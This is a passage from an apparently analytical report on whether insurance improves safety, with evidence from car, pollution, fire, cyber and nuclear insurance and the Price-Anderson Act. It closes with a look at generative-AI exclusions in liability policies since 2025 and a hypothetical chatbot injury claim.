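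Together, these figures imply that a typical law raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they got results they describe as "somewhat equivocal". One version showed a slight decrease in deaths and another a slight increase, and neither was statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who remained uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the damage. That is plausible, but an estimate that depends on the laws' effect on deaths is not very secure if that effect is so hard to detect.

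*On the Road Again* reaches a similar conclusion. It covers American states from 1982 to 2006 and links increases in minimum compulsory cover to higher death rates. Cohen and Dehejia also looked at no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability to other people after an accident, and estimated that these increased deaths by about 6%. Earlier researchers had disagreed, with some finding no effect or a decrease. But the estimate matters for any organisation that the law protects from claims, because it suggests that people may take less care when victims lose the right to sue, regardless of who holds the insurance.

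In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied what happens when a car insurer monitors its customers' driving. A large American insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, and beeped when it detected driving that counted against the customer. Volunteers got a small discount immediately, and good drivers got a further discount that began at renewal and continued afterwards. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

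Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with that driver's claims afterward, using unmonitored drivers to adjust for any general trend. They estimate that a driver was about 30% safer over a fully monitored period. Claims rose again once monitoring stopped. If companies behave like these drivers, which is far from certain, an inspection before the policy starts will improve safety less than continued observation.

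Only volunteers took part, and the people who refused may have been less able or willing to change how they drove. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the discount from that of knowing someone was watching. About a quarter of those who started did not finish, and the main analysis counts them as unmonitored.

Jin and Vasserman's paper also supports Abraham and Schwarcz's argument that competition discourages insurers from paying for knowledge that others can copy. The insurer kept its driving data private, so rivals could not use it to attract the safest customers. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that made the data public, the insurer had less reason to offer generous discounts and monitored fewer drivers.

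### Pollution insurance in China

Several Chinese governments have encouraged or required polluting firms to buy liability insurance, with mixed results. These programs started at different times in different places, so Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, compared changes at firms the programs had reached with changes at firms they had not. They found that firms made less effort to treat water pollution once the programs began. Effort fell less in places with strict supervision and among firms with strong environmental awareness.

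Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit-board firms to insure. They compared the change in environmental violations at these firms with changes in other industries and in a neighbouring city without the rule. Violations fell by 0.48 a year per firm, or 72%.

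Only about half of the firms obeyed the requirement, and insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured firms. The researchers find suggestive evidence that moral hazard caused this difference. Yet both groups had improved since the rule came in. Firms that expected to have to insure eventually had a reason to reduce their violations first, because insurers would look at past violations when setting premiums. If that explains the improvement, firms became more careful because they expected risk-based premiums, then somewhat less careful once they were insured.

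The Shenzhen result depends on recorded violations, which can fall because inspectors look elsewhere, while Chen and colleagues measured firms' efforts to treat their waste water. The two papers may also describe different kinds of policy and enforcement. Both are consistent with the theory that insurance reduces care when nobody monitors the insured firm. Chen and colleagues add that public inspectors may do some of this monitoring. In Michigan, too, private insurers' work supplemented federal standards and state inspections.

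### How fire insurers paid for a laboratory

Statistical comparisons can measure a change in leaks or claims, but are less useful for showing what insurers do day to day. Historians, lawyers and sociologists have described much of that work. The best-known success is in fire insurance. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, organised a mutual with other mill owners after his insurer would not lower his premium to reflect his fire precautions. This mutual and the other factory mutuals that followed inspected their members' mills and later promoted automatic sprinklers.

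Electric lighting created a danger that few insurers understood. Insurers sent William Merrill, a young electrical inspector, to examine the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The following year, fire insurers financed the small testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its staff tested wires, lamps and fire doors, wrote standards for them, and let manufacturers label products that passed. Manufacturers paid for tests because buyers, building inspectors and insurers looked for the label.

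By sharing the cost, the insurers overcame the copying problem that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. The hazard was also easy to study, because an engineer can overload a lamp cord in a laboratory, watch it catch fire and expect the next cord of the same design to do the same. It is harder to say how many fires the insurers prevented, because cities were adopting electrical codes and manufacturers were improving their products in the same years, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the laboratory.

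### Directors, employers and lawyers

Directors' and officers' insurers seem to have much less influence. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in the business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). Underwriters asked about a company's management and finances before setting a price, but they hardly monitored the company after that and rarely made cover depend on changes in how it was run. Baker and Griffith had expected insurers who pay when shareholders sue to press companies to govern themselves better.

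Premiums did not make up for insurers' lack of supervision. They were a small expense for a large corporation, so charging somewhat more for poor governance was unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. The managers who bought the policy were also the people an insurer would have had to supervise, so they had little reason to choose the strictest insurer. Baker and Griffith concluded that the insurance weakens the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits. They relied mainly on interviews, so their evidence is stronger on why insurers held back than on how much misconduct resulted.

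Shauhin Talesh found insurers much more active in employment cover, which pays when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. For *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), he attended industry conferences, interviewed people in the field and read the material insurers gave clients. Insurers were excellent private regulators if judged by the number of services they offered, which included telephone advice lines, model handbooks, training and reviews of company policies.

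But much of the advice was about lawsuits. Insurers taught employers to document decisions, follow procedures and handle complaints in ways that would look good in court. Some of this probably helps workers, since a manager who must write down a reason for firing someone may find that there isn't a good one. It can also leave workers' treatment unchanged while making mistreatment harder to prove. Insurers would see fewer claims either way. As in the earlier example of the firm that hired lawyers instead of taking high care, this makes the number of claims a poor measure of safety wherever victims must sue to be counted.

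### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurers have both problems, and the hazard they cover changes every few months. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read more than 200 policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators, along with application questionnaires and pricing rules. The questionnaires often focused more on the kind and amount of data a company held than on its technical defences. Many prices were based on the company's size and then adjusted for other factors. Some insurers lacked their own data and looked to competitors' prices.

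A questionnaire also depends on honest and well-informed answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an American electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the firm had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void. Cancelling a policy in this way is the low-cost enforcement that Ben-Shahar and Logue favour, but the false assurance came to light only after the attack.

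Insurers could learn from each cyberattack, but they often receive little information about its cause. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods heard this in interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, a company typically calls a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators so that their findings fall under the legal protection for communications between lawyer and client. To preserve that protection, some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a full report, or keep recommendations for better security out of it.

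Schwarcz and Wolff think these weaknesses are connected. Insurers asked imprecise questions because they didn't know which precautions worked, and they didn't know because the people who investigated failures had reasons not to share the results. Schwarcz and Wolff have since cited this record as a warning about AI insurance.

Defenders of the industry reply that the criticism describes a young market that has since matured. Ransomware caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, and insurers responded by raising premiums, lowering coverage limits and turning away applicants that lacked multi-factor authentication or secure backups. Some now scan clients' internet-facing systems during the policy and warn them of weaknesses. Insurers adopted these forms of refusal, conditions and inspection quickly once they were losing money.

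The evidence that they reduced attacks is less clear. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims and reported that some precautions, particularly the automated securing of computer settings, were associated with far fewer incidents. It also found that multi-factor authentication helped little unless a company used it throughout. Critics had thought this kind of learning was missing. However, Marsh McLennan has an interest in the results because it sells insurance and related advice. Companies that secure their settings well also probably do other things well, which may explain some of the difference in incidents.

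In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), an independent study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Jamie MacColl and colleagues took a moderately favourable view of insurance. They considered it one of the few market pressures that could make organisations improve their security. They also found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom, which weakens Avraham and Porat's claim that insurers profit by increasing the danger. But many organisations, especially small ones, had no cyber insurance, so insurers could not impose conditions on them. Premiums also began to fall in 2023 as insurers competed for clients again, and insurers that fear losing clients have less power to insist on expensive precautions.

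### Who chooses to be insured

Comparing the accident rates of insured and uninsured firms can mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Suppose 100 careful firms each have a 1% risk of an accident each year, and 100 careless firms each have a 3% risk. If 80 of the careful firms buy insurance, perhaps because they worry more about losses or have more to protect, and only 20 of the careless ones do, the average risk is 1.4% for insured firms and 2.6% for uninsured firms, even if insurance has no effect on safety.

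Suppose insurance changes nobody's behaviour, but insured firms have an average accident risk of 1.4% and uninsured firms 2.6%. Insurance would seem to cut the risk of an accident by almost half. If moral hazard then raised the risk at every insured firm by a quarter, their average would be 1.75%. They would still look much safer than the uninsured firms, even though insurance was causing accidents.

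Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a firm that knows it is dangerous has more to gain from insurance. Yin and colleagues cite a study of banks in Kansas, where members of a state deposit insurance scheme failed more often than non-members. The researchers couldn't tell whether insurance had made the banks reckless or reckless banks had joined. In Shenzhen, violations fell sharply among both insured and uninsured firms, but a simple comparison of the two groups would have made the insurance rule look harmful.

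Jin and Vasserman could separate the effect of monitoring from differences in who volunteered for it because they observed the same drivers with and without monitoring. Monitored drivers had 0.014 fewer claims per half-year than similar unmonitored drivers. Safer driving during monitoring accounted for 64% of that difference, and the rest arose because safer drivers had volunteered. An insurer that credited its device with the whole difference would have overstated the benefit by more than half.

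Michigan's law avoided most of this difficulty by leaving owners no choice. Before 1995, careful and careless owners alike used the state fund because it was so cheap, and afterwards they all needed private cover. But the result depends on how well Illinois and Indiana represent what Michigan would have been like without the change. Cohen and Dehejia studied many states that changed their laws at different times, so a coincidence in any one state matters less. Their estimate applies only to drivers who bought insurance because of the law, however, and people who would have bought it anyway may react differently.

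Interview studies also have a selection problem, because researchers choose industries already known for success or failure. The people they interview may exaggerate their own usefulness. Interviews are still the best way to discover that a lawyer suppressed a report or that an underwriter never called again after setting the price. A statistician with only claims data might mistake the absence of a report or a follow-up call for a sign that there were no safety problems.

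The statistical studies are also limited to events such as leaks, crashes and violations, which happen often enough to count. Michigan, for example, had hundreds of fuel leaks a year. An industry with 100 plants and a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster at each would average one disaster a decade, so comparing the ten years before a change in insurance with the ten years after it would show almost nothing about whether the change had worked. For catastrophic risks, researchers have to look at what insurers inspect and require, and judge whether it is likely to help.

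## The Price-Anderson Act and nuclear insurers

Nuclear power provides nearly seventy years of experience for examining whether insurers prevent catastrophes, though statistics can't settle the question. American insurers have covered nuclear power stations since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and limits their liability to the public after an accident. The Act also covers the companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, but the government promises to pay for their accidents, and they buy no nuclear liability insurance.

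### Why utilities could not buy enough cover in 1957

In 1954, Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors and let private companies apply for licences. Electric utilities hesitated because an accident could bankrupt them. Insurers would offer only $60 million of liability cover. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage.

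The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, explained the insurers' caution in a 2021 report to Congress. According to the draft in Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), a single loss could be catastrophic, nobody could credibly predict it, and there were too few reactors to spread the risk or bring in much premium. Insurers responded by pooling their money. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which dates from 1956, is a joint underwriting association, so its member companies share the risk on each policy instead of competing to sell it.

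Congress wanted money to be available for victims and private firms to build reactors without fear of unlimited claims. It required owners of large reactors to carry the $60 million in coverage that insurers would sell, and promised that the government would pay the next $500 million in claims. It capped total liability for any one accident at $560 million.

The government charged for its indemnity, but the fee did not depend on safety. *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the fee for the full $500 million at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. A reactor producing three million kilowatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year. In the earlier model, a flat premium like this gives the firm no reason to take care, although an actual utility also had its own plant to protect.

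Under the Act, nearly all the cost of an accident falls on the operator's insurance and indemnity, which also cover anyone else who may have to pay. State law still decides who is liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) repeats an example from the Senate's discussion of the bill in 1957, in which a badly maintained aircraft crashes into a reactor. The airline's liability to the public would be paid from the same fund. Victims don't have to work out whom to sue, but the arrangement also gives everyone except the operator less reason to be careful. A company that supplies a defective valve, for example, faces little risk of having to pay the neighbours' claims. Since 1966, operators have also had to waive most legal defences after a severe release, so victims of such an accident don't have to prove fault.

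### How reactor owners took over from the Treasury

In 1975, Congress required owners of large reactors to help pay for an accident at any large reactor in the country. They would pay only after an accident, through "retrospective premiums," and federal indemnity would shrink as their contributions grew. Owners at first owed up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' $400 million and the $160 million then available from insurers added up to the old limit of $560 million, so the government no longer had to indemnify large reactors.

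This second layer resembles the mutual of five firms in the earlier example, but the Act did not let reactor owners inspect one another or expel a careless member. The maximum contribution was also too small to matter much to a large utility until 1988, when Congress raised it to $63 million per reactor, more than twelve times the original figure, and linked it to inflation.

Congress has renewed the Act several times. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending it for only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it by 40 years in 2024, to the end of 2065.

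Federal indemnity still covers reactors below 100 megawatts. Their owners need between $4.5 million and $74 million of private cover, depending on the reactor's size and the nearby population, and the government pays the rest up to $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a NuScale Power plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, all of which would be covered by one policy of at most $74 million. Private insurers would therefore have much less money at risk in this new design than in a conventional plant with decades of operating experience. The NRC has been studying whether to require more cover.

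### A $20 billion accident

For large reactors, the Act requires cover equal to "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private sources, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC*. ANI is the only American pool selling this cover, so the requirement largely depends on how much ANI is willing to provide. ANI wrote to the NRC in July 2023, and the required amount rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, a date given by the American Nuclear Society.

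Suppose courts find that an accident at a large reactor did $20 billion of damage to the public. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the second layer, including one that no longer operates but still takes part. At the exact contribution set in the federal rules, $158.026 million per reactor, the bill divides as follows.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
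|---|---|---|
| First layer | ANI's members and their reinsurers | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of the 95 reactors, in equal shares per reactor | $15,012 million |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on the second layer | The same owners | $751 million |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3,737 million |

The owner of the damaged reactor pays about $166 million towards the second layer and surcharge, less than 1% of the harm. Every other owner pays the same amount per reactor, so a company that ran 20 other reactors perfectly would owe $3.3 billion. Although the cap is high for the industry as a whole, each owner pays little for its own mistake. If liability to the public were its only incentive, an owner would take precautions as though the accident did $166 million of harm.

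No owner has to pay more than $24.714 million per reactor in a year. Together, they would contribute at most $2.3 billion annually and would still be paying in the seventh year, so victims might have to wait for compensation.

Owners have never had to pay into the second layer. The most expensive American accident so far, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, stayed well within the first layer's limit. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. They returned several thousand dollars. Insurers eventually spent about $71 million, with $42 million going to claims and $29 million to expenses.

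For the last row of the table, the Act commits Congress to "take whatever action is deemed necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation for all public liability claims, but it doesn't specify a sum or a source for the money. If a court finds that damage may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, which Congress considers under special procedures. Victims receive none of this money until Congress approves the payment. Congress could use taxes or charge the nuclear industry more, but it could also disagree about the plan and approve less than victims need. Victims couldn't claim on their own home insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

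Damage from a nuclear accident could far exceed the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

### What the insurer's engineers do

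American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, employs engineers who follow plants from design through construction to operation. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers visit plants to gather information for underwriting and pricing, and they recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe. They also help investigate claims. WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) addresses their role in new projects, and in it an ANI engineering director discusses the checks insurers make before covering an unfamiliar reactor.

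John Gudgel has studied this work in the most detail. His *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023) treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the Act for AI developers, and relies on Gudgel's earlier dissertation to argue that ANI is a serious private inspector. ANI shares its inspection reports and recommendations with policyholders and has no rival that could copy its research.

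Inspections also affect a plant's premium, which ANI adjusts with an Engineering Rating Factor. Plants pay less if ANI's engineers rate them well. Similar risk-based premiums seem to have reduced leaks from fuel tanks in Michigan.

But premiums are small compared with what a reactor earns. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns nearly that much in a day. A poor rating that added 20% to the premium would cost the owner less than closing the reactor for six hours to fix the problem. Unlike the Michigan station owners, a power company could not pay for many safety improvements with what it saved on insurance.

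A refusal to insure would matter far more, since the NRC requires insurance and a reactor owner has nowhere else to buy it. But because declining to renew a policy could close a power station, the insurer will probably spend a long time asking for improvements first, and the station's owner knows that.

ANI also has less money at risk than its engineers' influence might suggest, because it pays at most $500 million whether an accident does $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. Trout notes that the business has been profitable and that insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence in their underwriting. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses on 243 alleged incidents. Those figures show that the pool can price and handle small claims, but they provide little information about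 a disaster that has not happened.

The years before Three Mile Island also show a limit to private inspection. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had never received a clear warning about the earlier incident. Federal law had required both plants to carry liability insurance, but neither their insurers nor their regulator had made sure that such a warning reached Three Mile Island.

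### After Three Mile Island

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect and share lessons from every plant. A presidential commission on the accident had just urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO sends teams, including engineers from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant.

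Before Three Mile Island, utilities had little reason to accept this kind of scrutiny. An accident at another company's plant could cost them at most $5 million per reactor, and nobody had seen how a serious accident would affect the rest of the industry. Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power in general. Executives realised that the worst operator in the country could put them all out of business, which is why Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

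Cleaning up the reactor damaged at Three Mile Island in 1979 took about 12 years and cost $973 million, but its owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980 to cover the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. It later absorbed Nuclear Mutual Limited, a smaller mutual that several utilities had set up in 1973 to insure against property damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires reactor owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance for each site, and only NEIL sells it.

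NEIL's members must belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing its property cover, and without that cover it would break a condition of its federal licence. This gives the mutual's members a way to put pressure on one another, which the Price-Anderson Act never gave the owners in its second layer.

INPO used its influence most forcefully against Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years. After the shutdown it took the unusual step of sending its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A federal inspector probably couldn't have influenced a company's choice of managers so effectively. But INPO had less success while its warnings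 were private, and the board acted after the government had closed the plant.

Both forms of inspection can also miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while the NRC and INPO were reviewing the plant.

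No one can say precisely how much of the industry's later safety record is due to insurers and INPO. The NRC tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning at the same time as INPO began its visits. These changes applied to every plant, so no group of reactors had only federal licensing or only private inspection. Changes that reached only some plants have been easier to study. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were transferred to new owners under electricity deregulation with those that kept their owners, and found that safety did not deteriorate. A similar comparison isn't possible for compulsory insurance, because every plant has to carry it.

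Meltdowns are too rare to show whether private inspections make reactors safer. The NRC's draft report gives a 5% probability of core damage over ten years. If that figure applies to the whole American fleet and private inspectors cut the probability in half, the chance of ten years without core damage would rise only from 95% to 97.5%.

The case for private inspection therefore rests mainly on what the inspectors do. INPO's sharing of operating experience probably prevents mistakes that a utility working alone would repeat. ANI's separate contribution is more doubtful, because its engineers inspect plants that federal and industry inspectors already know well. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked.

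### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Act call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for damages above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to measure the subsidy in 1990. They used the premiums insurers charged for the first layer of coverage to infer how likely insurers thought accidents of different sizes were, then extended the estimate to accidents with damages above the cap. They estimated the subsidy under the 1988 rules at about $22 million per reactor per year.

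In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated it at roughly $600,000. For a reactor that produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, the original estimate and the two later ones come to $2.80, 29 cents and 8 cents per megawatt-hour. Only the original would noticeably affect the price of electricity.

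The lower estimates are uncertain too, because they all depend on the probability of accidents that have never happened in the United States. A subsidy that is small on average can also leave victims with large losses if an accident happens. If a given reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident with $50 billion of damage above the cap, the expected cost would be only $50,000 a year, but an accident would leave victims with $50 billion in uncompensated losses.

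Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, can leave victims better off than they would be if a utility with unlimited liability went bankrupt. The argument is strong on compensation, since few reactor owners could pay $16.3 billion alone, but weaker on safety, because most of that money comes from the other owners.

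In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned power stations argued that the Act's liability cap, then $560 million, deprived them of fair compensation. A lower court agreed and found that the Act tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, reasoning that the Act left licensing as strict as before and that a utility would probably suffer the largest losses from an accident at its own plant.

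Three Mile Island seemed to support the Court's argument a year later, when the clean-up cost the owner and its backers far more than insurers paid to the public. But at Fukushima, the neighbours' losses were huge. The argument works best for accidents that wreck a reactor but release little radiation, and it relies mostly on federal licensing to prevent larger ones.

### Contractors who pay no premium

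Private companies, universities and other non-profit bodies run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites. If they cause a nuclear accident, the department pays what they owe the public, currently up to $16.6 billion. This indemnity applies even when a contractor was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. The department says it "self-insures" this risk, and it can promise to pay before Congress sets money aside.

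| | Owner of a large commercial reactor | Energy Department contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | About $1.1 million for a site with one reactor | None |
| First $500 million of damage | Private insurers | The government |
| Share of a larger accident | Up to $166 million per reactor | None |
| Limit on liability | About $16.3 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Outside insurer's inspections | Yes | Generally none |

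ANI has routinely refused to cover these contractors. It told Congress that the sites had a history of large lawsuits, a mixture of civilian and military uses, and contamination of unknown extent. Such a refusal might close a business in an ordinary market, but this work continued because the state was willing to carry the risk. The refusal doesn't prove that current operations are unsafe, since ANI was also worried about inheriting claims for old pollution. It remains open to covering a new facility.

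In 1998, ANI estimated that it might offer each contractor $200 million of cover for $500,000 to $2 million a year, or $2,500 to $10,000 per million dollars of cover. The rate at a commercial site in 2025 was about $2,200 per million. Because the department would have to reimburse the premiums, it calculated that insuring 60 main contractors would cost it $30 million to $120 million a year, and concluded that paying claims directly was cheaper. The calculation leaves out any accidents that an insurer's inspections might prevent, but contractors would have had little reason to improve safety if their premiums were reimbursed.

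The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents some of these companies, says that most contractors could not risk the work without the indemnity. Contractors have an interest in keeping it, but a university would be reckless to risk its endowment by running a plutonium laboratory without it.

In 1988, Congress required the Department of Energy to include the indemnity in every contract that involved nuclear risk, and raised its limit from $500 million to $9.43 billion. The same law allowed the department to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, so that companies protected from the cost of accidents would still be accountable for their conduct. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully broke the rules could face criminal charges. The department can fine a contractor for a violation that has hurt nobody, which makes the fine closer to a risk-based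 premium than to a lawsuit. However, the department also owns the site, wants the work finished and pays for any accident.

Congress exempted seven institutions by name from fines, along with their subcontractors and suppliers. They included the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, and AT&T, which managed Sandia without a profit. The department also automatically cancelled fines for other non-profit educational institutions. Supporters of these exemptions argued that the institutions earned little from the contracts and might leave if fines threatened their assets. As a result, the department could not collect fines even for serious violations at some of its most sensitive laboratories.

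The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) that the Department of Energy had put only some of its safety requirements into rules it could enforce with fines, more than ten years after the law passed. The auditors also saw no good reason to keep exempting non-profit contractors from fines, since these contractors by then received fees that they could use to pay them. Congress repealed the exemptions in 2005, but capped a non-profit contractor's fines at the fees it earns in a year.

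A later audit, in 2007, counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses at the three weapons laboratories since 2000. It attributed them to weak safety practices and poor oversight, and found that the department could not show whether its efforts to improve had worked. The department judged itself much more favorably in its 2023 report, claiming that its enforcement office has a "proven track record" and that the indemnity makes contractors more careful because it comes with safety rules and attracts better companies. The first reason is an argument for the rules, which the department could impose without such a generous indemnity if contractors would still accept the work.

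The fee the department pays for running a site gives it a stronger financial tool. In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. The repository stayed closed for almost three years. The department paid the laboratory's contractor about $6 million of a possible $63 million fee that year. It later cited the company for safety violations but imposed no fine, on the ground that it had already lost so much of its fee.

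## AI exclusions and AI policies since 2025

Most insurers began deciding which AI losses to exclude and which to cover by name only after businesses were already using AI under policies that didn't mention it. By contrast, American insurers formed a pool for reactor accidents before most commercial reactors existed, and excluded those accidents from ordinary policies. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is still "silent", meaning it falls under policies that don't mention AI (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). Nobody can measure silent cover exactly, because policies don't identify it. An insurer that never considered AI has usually asked the client nothing about it and charged nothing for it, so the premium gives the client no reason to use AI carefully.

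### The standard forms and Berkley's exclusion

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that insurers across the United States use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints the three that apply to general liability.

The AI exclusions follow the structure of the general liability policy. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which traditionally includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misuse of someone else's advertising ideas, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

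- CG 40 47 removes both kinds of cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work, which a builder, for example, relies on after finishing a job.

All three forms define generative AI as any "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". "Responses" is broad, since even a program that only answers yes or no gives one. The forms also don't specify whose AI must be involved, so an insurer could apply them to the client's own chatbot, a supplier's software or a voice cloned by a criminal.

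The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions broader still, because American courts often take it to require only some causal connection. A builder who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job might lose cover for a later claim about that job, according to the head of research at Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, in Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Some other exclusions are narrower and apply only to claims "for" a particular loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

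A broad AI exclusion can also hurt the insurer. National Law Review suggests that policyholders could ask courts to interpret the exclusion in their favor, because a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous. As of July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to read the new exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

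W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley wrote the clause for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary cover, which protects people who manage things like staff pensions.

The opening clause excludes claims connected with any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Because "alleged" use is enough, the policyholder may lose cover if a claimant merely asserts that AI was involved. The clauses that follow give examples, such as content that anyone creates or spreads with AI. Another example is the policyholder's failure to notice that a third party used AI to make something, as when a finance clerk pays an invoice after a call from a cloned voice. The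 exclusion also applies to the policyholder's AI policies and procedures, and to any breach of a legal duty in using AI.

The clause on policies and procedures is odd if insurers are supposed to encourage safety, because a company with strict rules for its AI loses as much cover as one with none.

Other insurers have written narrower exclusions. National Law Review describes one from Philadelphia Insurance that applies to content that a technology company uses generative AI to create for a third party. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion is wider, but applies only to the policyholder's own use of generative AI.

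### A chatbot injury and a rogue agent

Suppose a hardware retailer's chatbot tells a customer to clear a drain by mixing bleach with an acid cleaner. The fumes damage her lungs, and she sues. An ordinary general liability policy would probably pay under Coverage A. If the insurer had attached CG 40 47, it could refuse to pay, because the injury arose out of a system that creates responses. CG 40 48 would leave the claim covered, and CG 35 08 would matter only if the retailer had a separate products policy.

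The answer is less certain when a person relays the AI's output. If a shop assistant had asked the chatbot and repeated its advice, the retailer could blame the assistant's carelessness, but the insurer could still argue that the advice came from the chatbot. National Law Review considers a similar problem in medicine, where an AI note-taker invents part of a consultation and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the mistake, professional liability insurance should treat it as ordinary malpractice. If the software used the false note to issue a prescription without a doctor's review, it is less clear that anyone provided a professional service. The hospital could also seek compensation from the software's seller, although their contract may limit the seller's liability.

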